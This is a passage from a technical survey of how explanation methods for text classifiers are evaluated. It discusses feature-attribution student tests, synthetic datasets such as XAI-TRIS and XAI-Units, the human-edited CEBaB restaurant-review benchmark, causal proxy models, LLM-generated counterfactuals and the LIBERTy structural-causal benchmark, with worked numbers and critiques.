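The main teacher was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on film reviews. Seven feature attribution methods each marked the 10% of words they scored as most important. Training either pushed the students' attention (the weights with which a network combines words) towards the marked words or added the task of predicting the marks.

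A BERT student trained with the attention approach on 2,000 reviews agreed with the teacher 92.6% of the time without explanations and 92.4% with randomly marked words. Agreement was also 92.6% with LIME's marks, but rose to 93.6% with integrated gradients and 95.2% with the teacher's own attention weights. Attention weights also did well with students that have no attention mechanism, so the training approach doesn't fully explain their success. Across all pairs of student types and training approaches, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of 0.52.

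LIME did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the deletion scores from ERASER. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because LIME learns from texts with missing words, much like those in the deletion tests.

To check that the score could not be gamed, they included trivial explanations, which mark the first tenth of the text if the label is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. They report that these did not beat having no explanations, which is true for most of their students but not all. One exception was a BiLSTM (an older kind of network) without attention, trained on 4,000 reviews. It agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without explanations, 75.8% with random marks, 77.1% with LIME's and 77.4% with the trivial ones. For this student, an additional task seems to have mattered more than which words the explanation marked.

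The film reviews in this study are real, and so are the questions in a second experiment on question answering, so "synthetic, simplified" is the wrong description. Pruthi and colleagues also propose a general framework for evaluation, which seems to conflict with the complaint that the earlier attempts defined no unified approach. But their study has no reference answer for what the teacher relied on. The teacher is usually right, so imitating it is almost the same task as judging film reviews, and marking obviously emotional words could help a student whether or not the teacher used those words. When they repeated the test with 30 people as students, they separated the two tasks by selecting reviews so that the teacher was wrong on half of them. With random marks, 75% of predictions were correct, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME, but the differences were not statistically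 significant.

Feder and colleagues released their datasets partly to serve as benchmarks, so the complaint about benchmarks is also too harsh on them. But the three studies don't provide a shared comparison. Only one method, the simple comparison of observed groups, appears in more than one of them. Each study also uses its own score, and an error of 0.04 in a sum of probabilities can't be converted into percentage points of agreement between two models.

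### When the model ignores the planted rule

The template sentences are easy for an explanation method to handle because they express gender only through names and pronouns, whereas real reviews often convey a concept implicitly. The relations between concepts are also simple. The bars have a colour and a direction, and in CausaLM's gender test, race was known to be the concept to hold fixed. For a real review, someone has to guess which of many concepts are confounders, and some of them have no labels.

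Artificial data can also mislead the researcher who made them. Suppose a program writes 1,000 short reviews and labels them only by whether they describe the soup as delicious (positive) or awful (negative). By accident, all but 20 of the positive reviews end with an exclamation mark, and all the negative ones end with a full stop. A model trained on these reviews could learn to use only the punctuation and still label 98% of them correctly.

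| Review | Label under the planted rule | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was delicious! | positive | positive |
| The soup was awful. | negative | negative |
| The soup was delicious. | positive | negative |
| The soup was awful! | negative | positive |

An explanation that highlights the exclamation mark is correct for this model. But if the researcher scores explanations against the planted rule, this one gets no marks, while one that highlights "delicious" gets full marks even though the model never learned that rule. The model's accuracy barely reveals the problem, because the two rules disagree on only 20 of the 1,000 reviews.

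The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the true explanation depends on the model as well as the input, so a reference answer that comes from the data alone fails to account for the model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that when an explanation disagrees with such a reference, it is unclear whether the method or the model is at fault.

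The bars experiment shows how hard it is to guess what a network will learn. Direction determined the class in every version of the data, yet the network ignored colour when the correlation was 90% and relied on it at 99%. Goyal and colleagues and Feder and colleagues did not have to guess, because they ran the trained classifier on the altered inputs. Their reference answers therefore describe the classifier, though they may be flawed in other ways.

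An easier precaution is to check that the model follows the planted rule before scoring any explanations of it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does this with rules in the model's instructions, such as classifying a medical note as urgent whenever it contains the word "saffron". A model with 421 million parameters followed such rules 0% of the time on one kind of decision and 7% on another, although it was the best model on a different test in the same study. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed them 85% to 96% of the time overall, but some did much worse on rules that required two code words. Without this check, every explanation method would have looked bad when tested on the smallest model.

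*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a way to score feature attributions without ideal reference explanations. This avoids the problem of a wrong reference but gives up the main attraction of artificial data.

### The case for artificial data

Synthetic data lets a researcher introduce one specific difficulty and see which methods handle it, which is almost impossible with restaurant reviews. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) did this for suppressor variables, such as the patient's age in the blood pressure example.

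The pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, on a noisy background. In most versions, a classifier has to tell a T from an L. The shapes stay in one place in some of these versions, while their position and rotation vary in another. In a further version, every picture contains both shapes. One class has both shapes brighter or both darker than the background, and the other has one brighter and one darker. The pixels of the shapes serve as the reference answer.

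The background determines whether there are suppressors. If the noise in each pixel is independent, the pixels outside the shape are useless. If the noise is smooth, neighbouring pixels have similar noise. Say a pixel in the shape gets 1 unit of brightness from the shape and 5 from the noise, while its neighbour just outside gets only the 5 from the noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1. In another picture the values might be 3 and 2, and the difference is again 1. A good classifier will therefore use the outside pixel to cancel the noise, although that pixel by itself gives no information about which shape is present.

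Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods and four controls that don't use the classifier: random numbers, the picture itself and two edge-detection filters. Most methods did worse on smooth noise than on independent noise. In many cases, popular methods were not significantly better than random numbers or edge detection. On smooth noise, one of the edge filters beat nearly all the explanation methods when the shapes' positions varied, and again when both shapes were present.

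Clark and colleagues apply the same association requirement as Haufe and colleagues, so they count importance on the outside pixel as an error. A method may have lost to the edge filter because it reported background pixels that the classifier used. The edge filter's success also shows that a method can score well on this test without any information about the classifier. Clark and colleagues note that a model might use only part of a shape, which would be equally valid, and that their scores don't fully allow for this. The experiment is strong evidence against telling a doctor that the highlighted pixels are the ones related to the disease, but weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the classifier.

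Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them, so they know each network's mechanism exactly. Each network has one specific behaviour, an idea taken from unit tests in software, which check one small function at a time.

One network depends on an input for which zero is a meaningful value, as it would be for a heart rate. The input × gradient method multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, so an input of zero always gets a score of zero. This is why its average squared error on this test was 11.9, while most of the other methods had no error.

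Another test included DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. DeepLIFT should have been able to ignore some irrelevant inputs, but it had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Moving the step to where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended reduced the error to zero. People would probably have blamed DeepLIFT itself if the test had used a trained network with an unknown mechanism.

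Hand-built networks can also be unusually difficult to explain. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on a hand-built network in which some inputs cancel the effect of others, but only 0.060 on networks trained for the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that cancellation pushes the hand-built network's gradients to zero, whereas a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. They accept that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. Like the deletion tests, their reference scores also depend on a choice of baseline, usually zero.

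### What a failure or a success shows

A failure on artificial data can refute a general claim. Comparing observed groups gave a colour effect of 0.21 for a network that ignored colour, so this method doesn't reliably separate causes from correlations. The unrealistic bars don't weaken that conclusion. It would be strange to trust the method more on restaurant reviews, which contain more correlations, not all of them known.

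But this works only if the test is sound. The reference answer must describe the trained model, the software must implement the method as its inventors intended, and the method must be designed to answer the question being tested. The first DeepLIFT result does not meet the second condition, and some of the failures on XAI-TRIS may not meet the third. Even when the test is sound, a failure is weak evidence of how often the method will go wrong in practice, since the difficulty that caused it may be rare in trained networks.

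CausaLM's small errors show only that it can estimate the effect of gender when a sentence expresses gender through names and pronouns and the researchers know which other concept to preserve. Applying this conclusion to real reviews requires either a reason to think those conditions don't matter or a test without them. Abraham and colleagues later ran such a test on restaurant reviews that people had edited, and a simple baseline beat CausaLM.

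## 2022: counterfactual reviews written by people

Abraham and colleagues paid people to write the missing counterfactual reviews. They called the resulting dataset CEBaB, short for "Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark".

### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

The dataset starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 American restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were given a review and one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise). They had to make the review positive or negative about that concept, or hide any opinion about it (a value called "unknown"), without changing anything else. For example, one review read "The food was average, but the service was terrible." A worker who had to make the food positive changed only "average" to "above average". The review's typical rating rose from two stars to three.

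This produced 12,790 edited texts. Other workers then labelled the concepts in each text and rated it from one to five stars. Five people made each judgement, and a label counted if at least three agreed. By that standard, 99% of the edits met their goal, and 88% of the texts had an agreed star rating. In 642 cases, though, a worker checked their own edit. Discarding those workers' labels would have changed the majority in only 24 cases.

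A classifier trained on a review together with its edited versions could learn the effect of each concept by comparing them, which ordinary training data doesn't allow. The main training set therefore contains only one version of each review, for a total of 1,755 texts. A larger set of 11,728 texts includes the other versions and can be used to train explanation methods. No review has versions in both the training and test data.

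If any text in a family had no agreed label, the whole family went into the training data. Every text in the test set therefore has an agreed label, but the set excludes the reviews that people found hardest to judge.

### What the edits cost

Workers earned $0.25 per edit, so the 12,790 edits cost about $3,200. That is less than a third of what Kaushik and colleagues had spent on their film reviews and sentence pairs three years earlier. According to Abraham and colleagues' datasheet, the work ran from 31 January to 24 February 2022. Christopher Potts, one of the team, had downloaded the restaurant reviews in 2010.

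Labelling probably cost more than editing. At $0.35 for a batch of ten, five star ratings for every text come to about $2,600. Five judgements on each of the four concepts would add at most $10,600, if each item in a batch covered one concept. The total is then no more than about $16,400, before the platform's fees and the researchers' own time. (The team also had a pool of workers who had done well on its earlier projects, and these prices don't include the cost of finding them.)

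These sums fit the view that priorities, more than money, had delayed such a dataset. Cost is a more serious obstacle to covering many concepts, because each added concept requires more edited texts and more labels on every text. With 20 concepts instead of four, and the same number of edits per concept, the dataset would have about 66,000 texts with 100 concept judgements each. At the same prices, the edits would cost about $16,000 and the concept labels about $230,000.

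### Three ways to measure an error

Let $x$ be a review, $x'$ its edited version and $f(x)$ the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible ratings. The empirical individual causal concept effect is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f(x, x') = f(x') - f(x)$$

The hat marks it as an estimate, because $x'$ is one person's guess at the counterfactual review. An explanation method $E$ sees only the original review and, for some methods, the new value $c'$ of the concept. Its score is the average distance between the change it predicts and the actual change, over all the pairs in the test set $D$:

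$$\text{ICaCE-Error}(E) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x') \in D} \mathrm{Dist}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f(x,x'),\; E_f(x,c')\right)$$

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Write $a$ for the actual change, $e$ for the predicted one and $\lVert a \rVert$ for the length of $a$:

- The L2 distance, $\lVert a - e \rVert$, depends on both direction and size.
- The cosine distance, $1 - \frac{a \cdot e}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert e \rVert}$, depends only on direction. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions.
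- The norm difference, $\big|\lVert a \rVert - \lVert e \rVert\big|$, depends only on size.

Suppose a classifier gives probabilities for negative, neutral and positive, and an edit that makes the food bad moves them from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The actual change is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), with a length of 0.79. Two explanations might score as follows:

| Predicted change | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
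|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.05, −0.30): right direction, half the size | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6): right size, opposite direction | 2 | 1.57 | 0 |

The second explanation gets a perfect score on norm difference, even though it implies that bad food makes the review look better. L2 avoids that problem but favours predictions of small changes. A prediction that has the right size but is 60 degrees off in direction has an L2 error of 0.79, the same as a prediction of no change.

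### A stranger's review as the explanation

Abraham and colleagues included matching as a baseline, though it hardly counts as an explanation method. To predict how bad food would change the classifier's output on a review, matching finds another person's review with bad food and the same labels for the other three concepts, then subtracts the output on the original from the output on that review. The labels come from a separate classifier, and if several reviews match, the baseline picks one at random.

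The table gives each explanation method's error on a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars. "Observed groups" is the earlier studies' simple comparison of average outputs, and "random" subtracts one random list of probabilities from another. The middle columns show what each method receives to explain a new review.

| Method | Direction of the change | Labels for all concepts | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
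|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched review | yes | yes | 0.61 | 0.81 | **0.44** |
| S-Learner | yes | yes | 0.63 | **0.74** | 0.54 |
| Observed groups | yes | no | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| INLP | no | no | **0.59** | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | no | no | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | no | no | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | no | no | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | no | no | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

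In 2022 the result was embarrassing for the field, because a review by an unrelated person predicted the classifier's behaviour about as well as methods designed for the purpose. The classifiers are tiny by 2026 standards, and later methods have much lower errors on the same test.

The pattern was similar for three other classifiers, built on the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 and on an LSTM, an older kind of network. The matched review had the lowest norm difference for RoBERTa and the LSTM, and for GPT-2 its norm difference was 0.01 higher than the S-Learner's. Its cosine distance was always tied for the lowest or within 0.02 of the lowest.

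The matched review did worse on L2. The S-Learner beat it for all four five-star classifiers, and every other method except ConceptSHAP also beat it for the LSTM. When the classifiers only had to separate positive from negative reviews, the matched review had the lowest L2 error, at 0.18 to 0.20, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 for the best competitor for each classifier. The claim that a simple baseline beat almost everything is therefore fair for direction and size taken separately, but on L2 it depends on the task.

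Chance differences between the two reviews probably explain much of the weakness on L2. A single match often gives a change of about the right size but in a somewhat wrong direction, which L2 penalises heavily. The S-Learner uses only the labels, so it averages out these differences.

A later rerun supports this. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, tested the matched review on five classifiers and averaged the three distances into one error. They compared it with a random review that had the right value for the changed concept but ignored the other three:

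| Reviews used | Matched on all four concepts | Matched on the changed concept only |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Average of ten | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Matching on the other concepts helps, but averaging helps more. Ten carelessly matched reviews gave a lower error than one carefully matched review.

### Did the baseline win because it had more information?

Abraham and colleagues concluded that the field needed better explanation methods, but they also pointed out that the methods they had compared had not received the same information. As the table shows, the matched review and the S-Learner received the direction of the change and a label for every concept, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM received neither.

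Some methods don't account for the direction of a change, and this alone makes their cosine scores uninformative. If a review doesn't mention the food, adding praise for it and adding criticism of it should change the output in roughly opposite directions, but TCAV gives the same estimate for both. If the cosine distance between that estimate and one change is $d$, its distance from the opposite change is $2 - d$, so the average is 1 regardless of the estimate. TCAV's score of 1.00 is therefore little evidence of whether it measured the classifier's sensitivity correctly. Its other errors on BERT (0.82 and 0.78) are about what a method that predicts almost no change would get.

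INLP seems to avoid this problem because the original review usually indicates the direction of the effect. Of the six possible changes to a concept, four start from a review that already praises or criticises it. Removing praise lowers the predicted rating, and so does replacing it with criticism. INLP can only estimate the effect of removal, so its estimate will have the right direction in both cases but be too small in the second. This fits its results on BERT, where it has the best cosine distance and one of the worst norm differences.

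The fairest comparison is between the matched review and the S-Learner, which received the same information, and neither was clearly better. The strong conclusion that a naive baseline beats real methods therefore depends mostly on comparisons with methods that had less information. The results do support the narrower conclusion that someone who had concept labels and wanted to know how a specific change would affect a prediction had little reason in 2022 to use TCAV, ConceptSHAP or CausaLM. Those methods may still have measured something true about the classifier that this test does not cover.

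Information can't fully explain the scores, though, because one baseline did surprisingly well with none. The appendix of *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* includes a baseline that takes any review from the training set, regardless of its concepts, and subtracts the classifier's output on the original review from the classifier's output on that one. For BERT, its cosine distance was 0.53, better than the matched review (0.60 in the same experiment) and every method in the table. It also beat the matched review on cosine distance for the other three classifiers. It was worse on norm difference (for BERT, 0.55 against 0.44).

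For example, suppose a classifier is certain that a review has five stars, and an edit makes it certain of three. The change is (0, 0, 1, 0, −1). If a random review that the classifier considers a two-star review is used to predict the change, the prediction is (0, 1, 0, 0, −1). The cosine distance between the two is 0.5 because both move probability out of the five-star class, though into different classes. Almost any review with a different rating gets this partial credit.

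Another weakness is that all three distances treat the ratings as unordered categories. They would be unchanged if the random review had one star or four stars instead of two. An explanation that is wrong by one star scores as badly as one that is wrong by two. A cosine distance slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the effect of a concept.

### The diners' reasons and the classifier's

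Because people rated the edited reviews too, the dataset gives the effect of each concept on human ratings as well as on the classifier. The table shows the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive:

| Concept | Human ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues take the close agreement as a sign that the classifier has captured the real effects. That is reasonable for food and noise, but the classifier gives service about 45% more weight than people do, and ambiance about 37% more. Its ratings also change less than people's do when criticism of the food disappears from a review (1.00 star instead of 1.37).

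An explanation of the classifier has to match the right-hand column, even where those figures are wrong about diners. For example, a restaurant manager who wants to know whether the classifier penalizes slow service too heavily needs the figure of 1.42.

The benchmark is not very good at telling an explanation of the classifier from a description of diners. The appendix of *Causal Proxy Models* tests one baseline that always predicts the average change in human ratings and never runs the classifier, and another that predicts the average change in the classifier's own output. Using the human edits, their errors for BERT were almost identical:

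| Source of the predicted change | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Average change in the classifier's output | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The classifier learned from human ratings, so the two averages are similar, and individual reviews vary by much more than the remaining difference. A method could therefore score moderately well on faithfulness by describing how diners think rather than how the classifier works. A classifier deliberately trained to give too much weight to restaurant noise would make a stricter test.

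### How good are the edits?

The labels show that an edit changed the intended concept, but not that it changed nothing else. Abraham and colleagues print eight randomly chosen pairs, and at least two look doubtful.

One review read "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." A worker asked to make the review negative about noise replaced the ending with "an extremely loud restaurant". The edit also removed the remark about the hotel, and the rating fell from three stars to one. The measured effect of noise therefore includes the effect of no longer mentioning a hotel.

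The other doubtful pair is two edits of the same review, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" According to the majority labels, the first expresses a negative opinion of the ambiance and the second expresses none. The pair therefore counts as hiding a complaint about the ambiance, and the rating rises from one star to five. An explanation that predicted a rise of one star, close to the average for such changes, would be sensible but would get a large error. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how common this problem is.

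Editors also differ from each other. The dataset contains two independent edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and a goal. Most pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating, and Abraham and colleagues judge that the noise has no major impact. That seems slightly generous, since one star is about the average effect of turning bad service into good. Most differences were small when they compared average ratings instead, so part of the gap comes from rounding to whole stars. But if two equally good edits can lead to different outputs, a perfect explanation method would still have some error on this test, and nobody knows precisely how much.

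A classifier might also recognise the style of particular workers, because the same people wrote edits for training and for testing. Abraham and colleagues trained a model to identify which of the ten most productive workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so individual style is at most a minor problem. Editing in general could still leave traces, as it did in the film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues.

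The dataset is also narrow, covering one task in one domain with reviews from 2010. In their datasheet, Abraham and colleagues call it "highly limited" for real-world uses. Toker and colleagues add that the texts are short and simple and that the four concepts have no hierarchy, so no concept acts through a chain of others. Job applications are harder in this respect because education can affect work experience, which then affects the hiring decision. Two leading approaches later ranked in the opposite order on Toker and colleagues' own benchmark, which uses no human edits.

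The dataset's narrowness weakens the evidence from a good score more than from a bad one. Restaurant reviews are an easy case, so a method that has all the information it needs and still can't predict the effect of bad food is unlikely to do better on medical notes.

### Learning from the edits

None of the methods in the first comparison learned from the edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models*, also from 2022, introduced the first method that did. A causal proxy model is a second network that learns to imitate the classifier, including its responses to reviews that the proxy never sees. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and training then pursues two goals:

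$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, P(x)\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\, P(x; t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $P$ is the proxy, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one list of probabilities matches another. The first training goal is for the proxy to match the classifier's output on the original review. The second is to match the classifier's output on the edited review $x'$ when the proxy receives only the original review and an added symbol $t$ that stands for a change such as "food becomes negative". After training, the edited review is no longer needed, and the explanation for a new review is $P(x;t) - f(x)$.

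The training pairs can be human edits or matched reviews from strangers. These were the errors for BERT:

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each distance | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Proxy trained on matched reviews | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Proxy trained on human edits | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The proxy trained on matched reviews had an L2 error of 0.63, compared with 0.81 for the simple baseline, which uses the same kind of pair directly. Training on thousands of noisy pairs presumably helps in the same way as averaging ten matches. Training on human edits worked much better still, although there were only about a quarter as many of them.

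The improvement seems to come from training the proxy directly on what the test measures, which is how the classifier responds when one concept changes. More data alone doesn't explain it, since the S-Learner's L2 error only fell from 0.74 to 0.73 when it also received the human edits.

A second version of the proxy reserves a block of numbers inside the network for each concept, instead of using an added symbol. In BERT, each block has 192 numbers. To simulate bad food, the proxy copies the food block from another review that criticises the food. Training on this task forces the network to store the information it uses about food in that block. The errors were close to those of the first version (0.36, 0.45 and 0.27 with human edits). Developers can also use the blocks to see which words affected the output through a particular concept. In one example, "loud" had the strongest negative score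 for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" had high scores for service. "Delicious" also had a positive score for service, a mistake that developers could now see.

*Causal Proxy Models* suggests replacing the original classifiers with the proxies, since they predicted star ratings about as accurately. The second version also explained its own predictions better than the original's. For BERT, the L2 error was 0.38 for its own predictions and 0.45 for the original's. Replacement is attractive for a company that controls the classifier, but it doesn't help an outsider check someone else's. The proxies in these experiments also started from the classifier's weights, which an outsider usually can't get.

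The large improvement may partly reflect the workers' editing habits. The same workers, following the same instructions, wrote the edits used for training and testing, so a proxy could lower its error by learning how they tend to rewrite a review as well as how the classifier treats food. This concern applies less to the result for matched reviews, which no editor wrote, and that result still beat the earlier methods. Gat and colleagues object on practical grounds that every classifier needs its own proxy, so a developer choosing between ten classifiers would have to train ten proxies.

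*Causal Proxy Models* also tested a method that needed no proxy. Given six examples of human edits, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote each test review, and the classifier's output on the new text served as the prediction. For the LSTM classifier, this gave an L2 error of 0.49, lower than the 0.54 for the proxy with concept blocks. Generating about 4,000 reviews cost roughly $50, while the same number of human edits would have cost $1,000.

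## 2023 to 2026: counterfactuals generated by language models

GPT-3's rewritten restaurant reviews had been cheap and fairly accurate. In 2023, Gat and colleagues turned the idea into a general explanation method. They gave ChatGPT a review and told it to change one concept, such as the service, while leaving the confounding concepts unchanged. The explanation is the classifier's output on the rewritten review minus its output on the original. The method requires no access to the classifier's weights, and a developer can use the same rewritten reviews to compare several classifiers.

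Because generating text is slow, they also developed a matching method that is up to 1,000 times faster. It relies on an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. Take the lobster review with the rude waiter, and suppose the service should become good. The encoder learns to place four kinds of text at increasing distances from the original:

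1. The same review with the right concept changed ("Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter")
2. Another diner's review with the right concept labels ("A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service")
3. The same review with the wrong concept changed ("Excellent lobster and rude waiter")
4. Another diner's review with the wrong labels ("Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food")

ChatGPT writes the altered reviews for training. After that, the method only searches through existing reviews for the closest ones with good service.

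The table shows the results on CEBaB. Each error averages the benchmark's three distances over five classifiers and 24 changes of concept.

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples of human edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
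| Matching with the new encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Generated reviews did much better than matched ones. T5 may have had an unfair advantage, since it learned from edits by the same group of workers who wrote the test edits, but ChatGPT did almost as well with only instructions and no such examples. Matching did worse mainly because it had too few good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited reviews to the pool, the new encoder usually found them, and its error fell to 0.09.

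### When an explanation ranks effects correctly

Many people who use explanations only want to know which concept matters more. An employer checking a hiring model might ask whether gender affects its decisions more than experience does. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it gets such comparisons right on average. Write $S(C_1)$ for the score that a method gives to one change of concept and $S(C_2)$ for its score for another. The method is order-faithful if

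$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}(C_2)$$

The scores can be on any scale, as long as the larger effect gets the larger score. Gat and colleagues consider this ordering a minimum requirement for faithfulness and prove two results about it.

The first is that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet the requirement. The proof defines an approximate counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ by its relation to the true one, $x^*$:

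$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

The model's output on the approximate text may be too high or too low, but these errors average to zero, so the average estimated effect equals the true causal concept effect and the order must be right.

The second result applies to methods that use only the observed texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept in question. Gat and colleagues show that adding a hidden confounder to the process behind the texts, and choosing a suitable model, can reverse the true order of two effects without changing the method's answer, so the method must be wrong in one of the two cases. This is a version of the problem with the 200 invented reviews, which were consistent with two different effects of food.

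The first result is weaker than it looks because it assumes, without showing, that the errors in a language model's rewrites average out. Suppose bad food lowers a classifier's probability of a good rating by 0.50 on average, and bad service lowers it by 0.45. If the language model writes harsher complaints about waiters than diners do, its rewrites might exaggerate the effect of service by 0.10. The estimates would then be 0.50 for food and 0.55 for service, which is the wrong order, and rewriting more reviews would not correct it.

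There is some evidence that language models make unintended changes when they rewrite texts. *RATE* (2024) describes a check on reward models, which score the answers of AI systems. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The scores did not return to their original distribution, as they would have if nothing else had changed. *VoirDire* (2026) warns that a rewrite can pass its checks and still contain unintended changes.

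### Building the process that writes the texts

Nobody can write the exact counterfactual of a real review, because nobody knows the full process that produced it. In January 2026, Toker and colleagues avoided this problem by building the process themselves. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, starts from a structural causal model with an equation for each concept. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, acts as the last equation, taking the values of the concepts and writing a text that expresses them.

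For the counterfactual to be exact, everything random has to stay the same in both versions. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most probable word every time (deterministic decoding). But then each combination of concepts would produce only one text, and the texts would all sound alike. To vary them, they also gave GPT-4o a template, usually the outline of a real text, and a persona, a few facts about the imaginary author. Both vary between examples but stay the same in the two versions of each example.

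To produce a counterfactual, they follow three steps from Pearl:

1. **Abduction:** recover the noise values, persona and template behind the original text. With a real text this would require guesswork, but here the program recorded them.
2. **Action:** set one concept to a new value.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate every concept that depends on it, using the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the new text from the same persona and template.

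### A job applicant with a different gender

One of LIBERTy's datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants. Its equations use numbers for the categories, so a woman is 0 and a man is 1, and education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The equation for education is

$$\text{education} = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4 \times (\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \text{noise}\big)$$

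with the result limited to the range from 0 to 3. Consider a Black woman (race 0) aged 38 (age group 1), and let the noise be zero. Her education is 0.4, which rounds to 0, so she finished high school. If she were a man, the sum would be 0.8, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree.

The change then spreads further. The noise values in this table are invented, but the equations are LIBERTy's:

| Concept | Calculation before rounding | Woman | Man |
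|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) | 0.40, high school | 0.80, bachelor's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + 0.20 | 0.45, low | 0.90, medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + 0.10 | 0.60, 6–10 years | 0.90, 6–10 years |

So the structural counterfactual differs in three concepts, although the intervention changed only one. A person who edits the statement by hand would probably change only the words for gender. In an invented version:

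- Original: "I am a 38-year-old Black woman who started work straight after high school."
- Human edit: "I am a 38-year-old Black man who started work straight after high school."
- Structural counterfactual: "I am a 38-year-old Black man with a bachelor's degree."

Suppose a screening model ignores gender and class but adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant with a degree. The human edit gives an effect of zero, and the structural counterfactual gives 0.3. Both are correct, because the first measures the direct effect of gender and the second measures the total effect, which includes the resulting change in education.

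An auditor needs the direct effect to find out whether the model responds to the word "woman", and the total effect to find out how far it passes on existing inequalities. Researchers sometimes define one and then measure something closer to the other. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual as one that includes the effects on other features, but calls it intractable and uses language models to make minimal edits instead.

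The pairs in LIBERTy also differ in ways that no equation describes. In one pair, a male nurse in a psychiatric ward becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The name "James" disappears, the interviewer asks the questions in a different order, and the nurse gives a different reason for holding a lower-level licence. In another pair, a job applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, and the new statement claims experience of leading teams, which the original didn't mention. Because GPT-4o is part of the process, these changes count by definition as consequences of the intervention, though few people would say that everything else had stayed the same.

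Toker and colleagues had 13 people check samples of the texts. These reviewers found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. They also rated how plausible it was that the same person had written the second text of each pair in a parallel world, averaging 4.44 out of 5. These results are good evidence that the pairs are believable, but they don't show that the two texts in a pair differ only in the intended concepts.

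### Two scores for each method

LIBERTy scores the size and direction of predicted changes with the same average of three distances that Gat and colleagues used. It also applies order-faithfulness to individual texts. For two changes $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the same text, the score is the share of output classes for which these two differences have the same sign:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(c_1) - \mathrm{ICaCE}(c_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M(c_1) - M(c_2)$$

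where $\mathrm{ICaCE}$ is the actual change in the model's output and $M$ the change that the explanation predicts. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of a degree | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Actual effect of volunteering | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| **Actual difference** | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
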